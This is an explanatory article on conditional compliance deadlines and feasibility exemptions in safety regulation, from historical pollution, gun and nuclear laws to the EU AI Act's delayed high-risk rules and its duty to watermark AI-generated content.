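# Conditional deadlines and exemptions in AI safety regulation

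## What conditional deadlines and exemptions are

A conditional deadline is a compliance date that moves, or that a regulator can excuse a firm from meeting, depending on whether the technology needed to comply is ready. Legislatures write these deadlines into safety law when they want a protection that nobody can yet provide, or provide well. A control technology is the device, method or test that a firm needs to meet a safety requirement, such as a catalytic converter in a car or a watermark in machine-written text. Pollution law has used conditional deadlines for more than fifty years, but they are new in the regulation of artificial intelligence.

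One AI example is the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, adopted in 2024. Providers of generative AI must mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial, and their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Legislators set the duty to apply from August 2026. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) that improving one of these properties often weakens another.

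Later work on text watermarks supports this. In a common kind, a secret rule uses the preceding words to choose which words the model will slightly favour next. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured words. The more preceding words the rule depends on, the harder the mark is to forge, but the easier it is to destroy by light rewording. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared the main families of text watermark with the Act's four criteria and found none that satisfies them all. It did not score interoperability because too few measurements of it exist.

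A regulator with a gap like this can hold firms to the date anyway, exempt some of them, start the duty only when the methods mature, or keep the product off the market until then. Article 50(2) takes a less common approach and writes the exemption into the duty itself, so firms must comply only as far as is technically feasible. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost of implementation and the state of the art. Firms don't have to apply for the exemption, so disputes about feasibility are left until enforcement. Official guidance has since narrowed the room for dispute, and Orrick lists digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark among the mandatory measures.

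### Three basic forms

Most conditional deadlines pair a fixed date with an exemption, which allows a named firm or product not to meet a requirement for a limited time. Statutes also call it a waiver or a suspension. For example, the US regulator could suspend the 1975 car emission standards for one year. The eCFR's *Phase I NOX compliance extension*, a smaller example from the US federal code on power plants, gives the operator of certain boilers 15 more months to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides after demonstrating, "to the satisfaction of the Administrator", that the burner technology designed for the purpose falls short in ways the rule specifies. The firm carries the burden of proof, so if it fails to make its case, it must meet the original deadline and bears the consequences of not being ready. An exemption exposes the public to the extra pollution until it ends.

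New Jersey tried the opposite order with handguns. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) tied its deadline to the retail availability of personalized handguns, which only an authorised user can fire, rather than to a calendar date. The state's Attorney General had to report every six months on whether they were available. Once they were, dealers would have a set period before they had to stop selling every other type of handgun. Under such a law, an official, rather than the manufacturers, must establish that the technology is ready. Until then, manufacturers can sell as before, and the people whom the device would have protected go without it.

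According to Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a gun-safety group's guide to state law, the 2002 scheme was in effect from 2003 to 2019, and no gun on the market ever met its definition of a smart gun. In a statement from the New Jersey Assembly Democrats, sponsors of the replacement bill blamed the scheme for restricting access to smart guns. Their statement was advocacy rather than measurement, but the scheme clearly gave makers a reason to hold back, because the first to succeed would have triggered a ban on every conventional handgun in the state.

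A trigger can also depend on how dangerous AI has become rather than on whether a remedy exists. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany argues that legislatures should pass AI statutes now whose duties start automatically, for instance when models reach a set benchmark. AI companies have made voluntary if-then pledges, but Skladany finds these insufficient because they do not cover every laboratory, carry no penalties and let each company judge what is enough. A capability trigger starts the duty when protection becomes necessary, but nobody may be able to provide that protection by then, so a law of this type may still need an exemption.

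In the third form, the law forbids an activity until the technology exists. California has barred new nuclear power plants this way since 1976. Under *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code (2019), the state's energy commission may not certify a new plant until it finds that a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The finding doesn't require a disposal site to be available. The commission then reports to the legislature, where either house can send the finding back within 100 legislative days. If the commission reaches the same finding again, only a statute passed by both houses can block it. The law exempts four named reactors, an example of grandfathering, which means exempting products already on the market (here, plants already planned) from a new rule.

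Here the burden of the wait falls on the would-be builder and any customers who would have wanted the power. The builder cannot end the wait, because the proof depends on a federal approval that no utility can grant. The Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), written by supporters of the bar, counts half a dozen failed bills to get around it in twenty years, with another defeat in April 2026. However, fifty years without a new plant is a poor measure of the burden the bar has imposed. Ralph Cavanagh, a former director at the Natural Resources Defense Council, argues in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility has been interested in building at nuclear power's price.

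### Technology-forcing

Technology-forcing means setting a requirement that existing technology cannot meet, to make firms develop technology that can. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, treat it as a matter of degree. The range runs from standards that legislators base on health alone, regardless of how firms would meet them, to rules that require the best equipment already available, which spread existing technology without creating any.

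A fixed date with a narrow exemption is best suited to forcing firms to develop new technology. Gun makers could comply with New Jersey's law by doing nothing, and California's law put pressure on utilities that had no power to approve a method of waste disposal. But a fixed date loses force if firms expect relief from it. Ashford and colleagues held that firms may do nothing if a rule is too uncertain, and develop only the minimum needed to comply if it is too certain. If that is right, the terms of the exemption matter about as much as the date.

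### What exactly is missing

"Not ready" can describe three quite different situations, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Sometimes the control technology does not exist or does not work well enough. A text watermark that resists both erasure and forgery is a current example. These cases require research, and a deadline can push firms to do it.

Sometimes usable methods exist, but nobody has agreed what counts as compliance. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concluded that no text-marking method can be interoperable without agreement among providers, and between providers and regulators. Such an agreement can come from a standards body but not from any single firm. Until it exists, it makes little sense to have each firm prove separately that it is missing. The usual relief is a grace period, which gives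 a whole class of firms or products extra time to comply without individual applications. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI partly because it lacked harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that firms can follow to be presumed compliant with EU law.

Sometimes the technology and the specification are both in place, but there are too few evaluators, auditors or officials to check the result. The remedy is then money, training and accreditation. Such a shortage delayed a decision under US air-pollution law. In November 1977 the Pennsylvania Electric Company asked for permission to try a new coal-cleaning system instead of conventional scrubbers. Ashford and colleagues recount that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took several years just to decide whether the system counted as innovative. The statute was vague on the point, and the office in charge was an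 enforcement division with other priorities. Checkers can also lack tools. Auditors of the EU marking duty would want one detector that recognises every provider's watermark, but Souverain describes such a detector only as an ideal.

A regulator who is wrong about what is in short supply can set terms that achieve nothing. For example, it might require more research from firms that are waiting for a standard, or give firms that need audits another year without hiring more auditors.

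### The parts of an exemption

A well-specified exemption settles seven matters in advance. Most of them appear in the 1970 US Clean Air Act's suspension clause, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

- Who may apply: any firm under the duty, or only the makers of certain products or the operators of certain plants.
- The feasibility finding, an official conclusion, on stated evidence, that a requirement can or cannot be met with available technology. The Clean Air Act put the burden on the applicant and added an outside check, a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences. "Available" needs a definition too. The court let the EPA project how existing devices would improve before production began, provided the projection had a reasoned basis.
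- The effort condition, a term that grants an exemption only to firms that have tried to develop or obtain the technology. The 1970 wording was "all good faith efforts".
- The interim standard, the weaker requirement that applies while the full one is suspended. Without it, relief from a strict limit may mean a return to the old one.
- Length. The car makers could get one year. Some later US waivers for new pollution technology ran for up to seven.
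- A limit on renewals, best expressed as a longstop date: the date on which the duty applies even if the awaited condition has not been met.
- Publication of the decision and the reasons for it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists good practices in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It recommends that agencies establish standards and procedures, treat similar applicants equally, invite public comment, state how long a waiver lasts and give written reasons. It also advises an agency that keeps granting similar waivers to rewrite the rule. But the list covers all kinds of waivers and accepts an indefinite duration if the agency announces it, which is too loose for an exemption that is supposed to end when a technology arrives. It also lacks an effort condition and a longstop date.

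Vague terms can also defeat an exemption by deterring the firms it was meant for. In 1977 Congress created waivers for plants willing to try innovative pollution controls. A new plant could qualify only if its technology had not yet been "adequately demonstrated" and the EPA found that it "will operate effectively". The EPA published no guidance on how a technology could meet both conditions, and its enforcement office read the clauses narrowly because it feared that many firms would apply just to delay compliance. By January 1980, according to a government-commissioned study that Ashford and colleagues report, the agency had received only five applications for new plants and about 18 for existing ones, and had approved one. Agency staff and industry both blamed the ambiguity and the time limits, since an existing plant whose experiment failed got no extra time to install conventional equipment.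 Three years is a short record, though, and the count doesn't show whether the drafting was at fault or few firms had anything new to try.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who decides on relief before knowing whether the technology will be ready in time may refuse relief that firms need. Those firms then face a duty they cannot meet, and may have to cut or halt production. The regulator may also grant relief that firms do not need, in which case the public goes without an achievable protection and firms learn that the deadline can be moved.

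In 1972 George Allen, an EPA official who sat on the panel that heard the car makers, argued that wrongly refusing to relax a standard is safer than relaxing it too early. The agency can still relax the standard if nobody can meet it when the date comes, but it cannot reverse an early relaxation once firms have relied on it.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed, mainly because of the effect on competition. Late relief tends to set the standard at whatever the slowest large firm can achieve, after the leader has already tooled up for the strict limit. Since the cleaner cars of the time also drove worse, the leader would have been selling an inferior product against rivals the government had just excused, and the judges saw no remedy for that. They also had the Academy's estimate that one more year under the existing limits would add little pollution. They concluded that wrongly refusing relief was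 the more serious risk, so the companies had to show only that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, while the EPA had to defend the method behind its optimistic forecast.

This ranking holds only if the extra year does little harm and the leader suffers for leading. Where the harm is large or irreversible, the same weighing of errors favours refusing relief, and where the safer product is also the better one, late relief hurts the leader much less. The court's other argument, which applies more widely, was that a regulator can enforce a rule more strictly when the rule has a limited safety valve, because hard cases can get relief. For that reason, the judges insisted that their view of a one-year suspension did not support a second.

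### Kinds of evidence

AI rules of this type are too new to have much of a record, so judging whether they produce the missing technology requires several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Legal records (statutes, applications, decisions) show the terms, who asked for relief and who got it, but not what firms would have invented under other terms. Economic models show what follows if firms and regulators behave as assumed. They can expose a bad incentive before anyone enacts it, but their results may depend on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as safety productivity, meaning how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Case histories give the order of events and the reasons people had at the time. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares two US mandates on the same car makers. Catalytic converters came into use, while airbags did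 not become compulsory for nearly twenty years. The paper attributes the difference to politics and implementation rather than cost or complexity, which is plausible, but two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Statistical studies cover many firms or many rules and can estimate an average effect, usually on something countable such as patents, which may or may not be the safety anyone wanted. They also have to account for the fact that regulators do not set deadlines at random, and may well set strict ones where they already expect the technology to arrive.

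## The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until it had confirmed that firms had the means to comply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the delay but dropped this condition. The rules now have two fixed start dates, and firms do not have to do anything in return for the extra time.

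### What the rules demand

Two groups of systems count as high-risk. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, border management and policing, and officials call the systems built for them stand-alone. AI in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, can also be high-risk, and officials call it embedded.

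A provider (the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must manage the system's risks, check the data used to develop it, document how it works, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements, before it is first sold. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need an approved outside body to do it. Employers and others who use the systems also have duties.

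Most of this takes sound engineering and good records rather than new inventions. Robustness is the hardest part, because nobody can yet fully protect a model against inputs designed to fool it, but the Act requires only an appropriate level of robustness. Firms mainly lacked an agreed meaning of "appropriate". The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, and without them each firm has to choose its own interpretation and defend it later.

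### Why the August 2026 date failed

The rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to embedded ones a year later. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to name the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. The Commission expected that keeping to the original schedule would raise costs and slow innovation.

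Its evidence came largely from consultations on EU digital policy in general, which drew 718 responses in spring 2025 and 513 that autumn. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a research briefing for the Parliament, reports that several business groups asked for a new timeline in the autumn round, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

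The Commission was responsible for part of the gap. Less than nine months before the deadline, it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and how to apply the requirements. The Act also lets it issue common specifications as a substitute when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but these were late too.

### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the standards, are aiming for the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures from that October, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS adds that the measures reduce the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the technical committee warned that they could damage consensus. Weaker consensus would make the standards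 less useful, since a standard is useful largely because the people who must apply it have agreed on it.

A month later the committee met in Copenhagen. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed there for the "long-overdue" standards, whose drafts varied in maturity. In May 2026 the Commission still expected the first standards that year.

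The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after each standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act. Firms that follow a standard are presumed to comply only once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. So even if CEN and CENELEC meet their target, providers of stand-alone systems will probably have about a year or less to work with usable standards before their rules start.

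The final law may also have added to the standards that still need to be written. It moves machinery from the AI Act's direct scope to a separate machinery law, which will eventually need its own AI standards. Until then, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards. Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could delay standards in those sectors.

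### How the trigger would have worked

The Commission's conditional deadline had three steps.

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines could all count.
2. The rules would start six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for embedded ones.
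3. If the decision came too late, or never came, the rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

The dates in the last step are longstop dates, so the trigger could only shorten the delay. For instance, a decision on 1 January 2027 would have started the stand-alone rules on 1 July 2027, five months before the longstop. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date.

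| | AI Act as adopted | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded systems (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The decision was a loosely drafted feasibility finding. The Commission did not define "adequate", and because guidelines could count, it could have started the clock before any harmonised standard was in place. It set itself no deadline for deciding and gave firms and consumer groups no way to request a decision. It would also have been judging the readiness of materials it was partly responsible for producing.

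Firms worried most about the timing. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), a client guide from the law firm William Fry, warned that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would arrive. It advised firms to keep preparing because the proposal might not pass.

The longstop dates limited this uncertainty. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, so even an immediate decision could not have started the rules for stand-alone systems before late January 2027. This left a window of about ten months in which they might begin. Six months' notice is still short for a firm that has to redesign a product and book an outside assessor.

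### Why fixed dates won

The Council settled on fixed dates in March 2026, and the Parliament's two lead committees did the same five days later by 101 votes to 9. Both adopted the latest start dates in the Commission's proposal and removed the possibility of an earlier start.

They justified the change as a way to provide certainty. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason, and Arba Kokalari, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, called for "predictable, stop-the-clock" rules. When the law was finally adopted in June, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* also said it would provide greater legal certainty. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that the legislators wanted to avoid further delays.

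Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had proposed the same two dates. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, welcomed the change, saying it met a call by FESI, the sporting-goods federation, for "the removal of conditionality".

Other firms wanted the condition kept or strengthened. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The split makes sense because small companies rely more heavily on standards for specific instructions than large ones, which can pay specialists to interpret vague requirements. If the standards are delayed again, small providers have the most to lose from a fixed date, although the Commission's longstop would have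 exposed them to the same risk.

Fixed dates also give companies more reason to help finish the standards on time, provided they believe the dates will hold. Industry experts help to write European standards, and under the trigger, slow work could have postponed their employers' duties until as late as the longstop. With a fixed date, the duties apply even if the standards are late, and those employers would then have no agreed way to meet them.

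Dropping the Commission's trigger probably reduced protection only slightly. If the standards appear in December 2026 and the Commission takes three months to review them, a decision in March 2027 would have started the stand-alone rules in September, less than three months before the fixed date. The legislators had good reason to drop the trigger because the Commission had drafted it so loosely. The weaker parts of the law are the ones the Commission and the legislators agreed on.

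### Was more time justified?

Supporters of the delay argue that firms should not have to comply before they know what compliance requires. A firm that guesses may pay twice, once for its own solution and again if the standard requires something else. National authorities might also read the same requirement differently. The legislators accepted both points, concluding that the likely rise in costs did not justify keeping the old date. Niestadt cites a Commission estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also considered the extension reasonable.

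Consumer and campaign groups saw the delay as a concession to industry. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the wider package was "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Soares reports that, according to an analysis by two campaign groups, 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures show who had access, but not whether the August 2026 deadline was workable. Supporters of the delay have the better case on that point, because the rules would have protected people poorly without authorities to enforce them or bodies to assess products.

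It is harder to judge whether sixteen months was the right length, because the Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept, because the Council and Parliament soon chose between a trigger and fixed dates, and they could also have considered a shorter or partial delay. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment when it has alternatives to choose from. Without an assessment, there is an estimate of what businesses save but none of the harm to people whom an unregulated system wrongly rejects for a job or a benefit.

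The amending law also took effect only six days before the old deadline, eight months after the Commission had proposed it. By then, a firm that had followed William Fry's advice had paid to prepare for August 2026, while a competitor that counted on a delay had saved its money. The D.C. Circuit had worried about this outcome in the 1973 case on car emissions. The European firms that prepared at least keep what they built, and most of it should still be useful in December 2027.

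### The reward for launching early

A delay normally leaves the public without protection for some months. This one can reduce protection much more, because the grandfathering rule in Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. The original cut-off for this exemption was 2 August 2026. The new law moves it to the new start date, so any stand-alone system first sold in the sixteen months after August 2026 can also be exempt.

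In recital 39, a passage of the preamble that guides interpretation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that the exemption applies to a type and model of system, not just to the units already sold. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without new certification.

A company that makes software for ranking job applicants, a use that falls under Annex III, might sell its first copy to a retailer on 15 November 2027, seventeen days before the rules start. It would need no conformity assessment under the Act, either for that sale or for selling the same product to other private employers in 2028 or 2035. Those employers would also be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, because the exemption covers everyone the Act calls an operator, including users.

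A competitor first sells a similar product on 15 January 2028. It must meet all the requirements and complete a conformity assessment before that sale, and its customers take on the duties of users. On the same day, the first company can offer those customers a new copy of its November product, and none of these obligations apply.

The first company loses its exemption if it changes the design significantly. Under the recital, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but only a "significant change" makes the full rules apply, so it is unclear whether minor updates or retraining on new data would end the exemption. A product that its maker rebuilds every year may not stay exempt for long. The rule also gives the maker a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would treat applicants more fairly.

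Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply. Soares gives it as 31 December 2030, but both the Commission's proposal and the final law set 2 August 2030. The later date seems to come from the preceding paragraph, Article 111(1), which covers components of the EU's own large IT systems, such as those for borders and visas. If the November product was intended for a city council's recruitment office, its provider and the council must bring it into compliance by 2 August 2030.

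Critics made this objection before the law passed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and predicted that firms would rush to release their riskier systems, since these carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also expected firms to race to market.

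Caroli's point follows from the text of the law. Opponents of the delay also predict a race to launch before the cut-off, but nobody has yet shown that companies are launching earlier. A company can only exploit the cut-off if it has a product ready to sell, and cautious customers may demand a compliant one anyway. But a fixed date makes an early launch easier to plan. Under the Commission's trigger, companies might have had only six months' notice of the cut-off. The fixed date gave them sixteen months from the old deadline to the new one.

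Some protection for existing systems is reasonable, because without it a provider that sold its product lawfully would have to redesign or withdraw it, and customers might have to replace software that works. This justifies a transition period, but not an indefinite exemption for new copies. The legislators did set end dates for some existing systems. Those used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, and older generative AI systems have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Extending the August 2030 date to private users would have removed most of the reward for launching early.

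### What firms owed in return

The delay is a grace period, so no firm had to show that it could not comply. The law also did not require providers to do research, submit a compliance plan or contribute to the standards in exchange for the extra time.

A research condition would have done little for firms that were waiting for a standard. Legislators might have helped more by asking providers to publish how they were interpreting the requirements, or to share test results with the committees drafting the standards. Either would have given those committees evidence about what works, with only modest extra work for firms that were already preparing.

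The lack of interim rules is harder to defend. The law postpones all the high-risk requirements together, including those that firms could already meet. A provider can document a hiring system, record its errors and assign a person to review its decisions before anyone agrees on a test for robustness. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still protect job applicants, and the AI Act's outright bans still apply, but no reduced version of the high-risk rules is in force during the delay. Legislators could have delayed only the requirements that depend on standards.

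They also left no way to adjust the dates if standards arrive earlier or later than expected. Firms have until December 2027 even if usable standards arrive early that year, and the duty starts then even if the standards are late again. Under Recital 40, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the article that sets the dates includes no consequence if they are late.

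The law sets 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as strict longstop dates, with no renewal procedure and no official who can grant more time. But the legislature can still amend them, as it did the original dates. The Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Cyprus News Agency. The final text, which covered many other matters, passed by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the law firm Morais Leitão (2026). If the standards are still missing in autumn 2027, firms can repeat the argument for relief that succeeded in 2026, and the least prepared firms will have the most reason to do so.

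## AI laws that excuse what is not yet technically feasible

For high-risk systems, EU legislators moved the compliance deadline for everyone. Other rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, keep the deadline but require only what is technically feasible. Similar clauses apply to AI-made images in California, the detection of child abuse material on British platforms, and the outside testing of the most capable AI models. These clauses differ mainly in who decides what is feasible and whether a firm must work to expand what is feasible.

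### How marks work and where they fail

Providers can attach a signed note to a file. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, does this for images. The note records that Claude made or processed the file and is cryptographically signed under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use. Anyone with a C2PA tool can read the note, and altering it invalidates the signature. But the note is easy to remove because it isn't part of the picture itself. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and websites that strip metadata from uploads delete it.

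Providers can also hide a watermark in the content, for example by making small changes to an image's pixels. These changes can survive cropping or compression that would delete a note attached to the file, but heavier editing can still erase them. If someone uses AI to remove a lamp post from a photograph, even a stronger mark would show only that AI processed the picture, not that the rest of it is real.

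Text copied from a chat window has no file to store a label in, so it can only carry a watermark. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would work equally well. Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, which replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Some other watermarks make the model favour certain words, but this one changes only the source of the randomness. A detector with the key checks how often the words in the text match the choices the key would produce.

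A simplified case shows why length matters. Suppose every free choice is between two equally likely words, so that unmarked text matches the key half the time by chance, and an editor rewrites a third of the marked words. A text with 120 free choices will still match about 100 times, while an unmarked text would match about 60 times and almost never reach 100. A text with 12 free choices will match about ten times, and roughly one unmarked text in fifty does at least as well. Real rewording does more damage, because changing one word also disturbs the choices that depended on it.

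Some text allows few free word choices, however long it is. Only one word correctly completes the title of Newton's *Principia*, and much computer code breaks if a term changes. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could stamp them as AI output. Anthropic's explanation, published two days later, partly addresses this concern. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. A positive result therefore means Claude was probably involved, not that it wrote the text. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it, since another company's model would use a different key.

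Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest to watermark. SynthID-Text adds its watermark in the software that picks each word, not in the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can skip that step. A developer can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but a user can keep training the model until the watermark fades.

### What "technically feasible" covers

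*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes Article 50(2) of the AI Act in full. The first sentence of the article requires AI-generated content to be marked. The second requires the marks to meet four quality criteria, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The third exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material, as well as certain lawful uses for fighting crime.

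Because the excuse appears only in the second sentence, a provider that cannot make a robust mark must still apply a weak one. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* applies the excuse to the whole marking duty, which would allow unmarked output whenever marking was infeasible. The narrower reading fits the text better and is also better policy, because a weak mark still identifies output that nobody has tried to disguise.

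Because cost counts towards feasibility, providers can also argue that a method works but is too expensive. For text, this argument looks hard to sustain. Anthropic reports that its watermark adds no tokens (the short units of text that models process and customers pay for) and has a negligible effect on speed. Google DeepMind watermarked responses to part of the traffic to its Gemini model and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, however, and some critics insist that interfering with word choice must make the writing worse. *The Watermarking Era*, a newsletter on the AI Act (Uuk, 2026), summarises a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She concedes a loss of quality only in very short texts.

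A provider that relies on this excuse more than the law allows risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies.

### A code that settles most of the question in advance

Few providers will have to develop their own argument about what is feasible, because the EU has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began.

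Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the code's main terms. If no single technique can meet the Act's four criteria, providers must apply at least two layers of marking. Free-form text needs only one, because it cannot carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. The code therefore excuses short text from marking, although the Act's wording excuses only shortcomings in the marking's quality. Bontcheva said the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers. There is a sound statistical reason for a threshold, but a fake review or social media post can easily be shorter than 150 words.

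The final code is also less strict than its drafts. The first draft required providers, "where necessary", to keep fingerprints of their output (compact records for later comparison) and internal logs. Both are now optional. The final code relaxes the requirements for building marks into models, which matter most when the weights are open. Slaughter and May, another law firm, reports that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in content that has lost its marks, is optional too because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

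Some of the remaining duties contain their own feasibility clauses. IPTC, a news industry standards body, quotes a measure requiring signatories to keep the metadata on material that users feed into their systems "to the extent technically feasible and recognisable as per open standards". Signatories must also forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, but this ban will mostly restrain people who did not intend to deceive anyone.

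The code requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn. Providers have yet to build such a system. They can use a common access point that routes queries, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector run by a consortium, or any other method that works comparably well. A deadline is appropriate because what is missing is an agreement among providers, and most of the firms that have to reach it have signed the code. However, the last option is so open-ended that authorities will have to decide how much interoperability is enough.

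Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. The Commission warns that firms using other methods must persuade national authorities individually. The law behind the Digital Omnibus describes the code's legal effect as limited, and signatories do not get the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards provide. The same law gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI unit, exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and it will therefore also judge whether the leading chatbots' marks are good enough.

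None of this obliges a provider to improve the technology. Slaughter and May report that the code encourages signatories to invest in research, but a firm that does none can still comply. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and better methods can become mandatory then. This gives providers a reason to hold back, because a company that demonstrates a stronger text watermark may raise the standard it has to meet. Gun makers had a similar reason under New Jersey's handgun law. Firms that sell marking and detection tools can also sign the code and have an interest in showing that better methods work, but they may struggle to prove what is feasible without access to the large providers' models.

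### The grace period to December 2026

The amending law by the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave extra time only to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(4), those systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer systems had to mark their output from the day they launched. Secondary sources do not always agree on who received the extra time. Freshfields, for example, gives the correct cut-off at one point but later describes the whole provider duty as deferred to December.

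The Commission originally proposed a six-month grace period, to 2 February 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Legislators reduced it to four months, saying providers needed some time to adapt "without disrupting the market". Providers did not have to apply, prove any difficulty or show progress, but the relief ended for every system. A system launched just before the cut-off gained four months, whereas a high-risk system launched before its own cut-off may stay exempt indefinitely.

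Many providers had promised to follow the code by the time the grace period ended. The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It does not include xAI, the image generator Midjourney or the voice company ElevenLabs. These three firms may well mark their output in other ways, but they cannot cite the code if an authority asks why a mark is weak.

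In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking the output of every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August onwards. It applies the marks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to one region. This commitment is not evidence of which marks were in use. In mid-August, Anthropic was still working on its older models and expected to add watermarks over the coming months, so it was using the grace period as intended. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* noted that detection tools were still unpublished, though Anthropic promised one soon.

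Detectors matter as much as watermarks, because a watermark that only its maker can read does little for the public. Even with every detector in place, access will be uneven. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code reserves less reliable tools, including watermark detection for free-form text, for specialists. That protects people from false accusations based on unreliable results, but a teacher or reader who suspects a text is AI-generated may have nowhere to check it.

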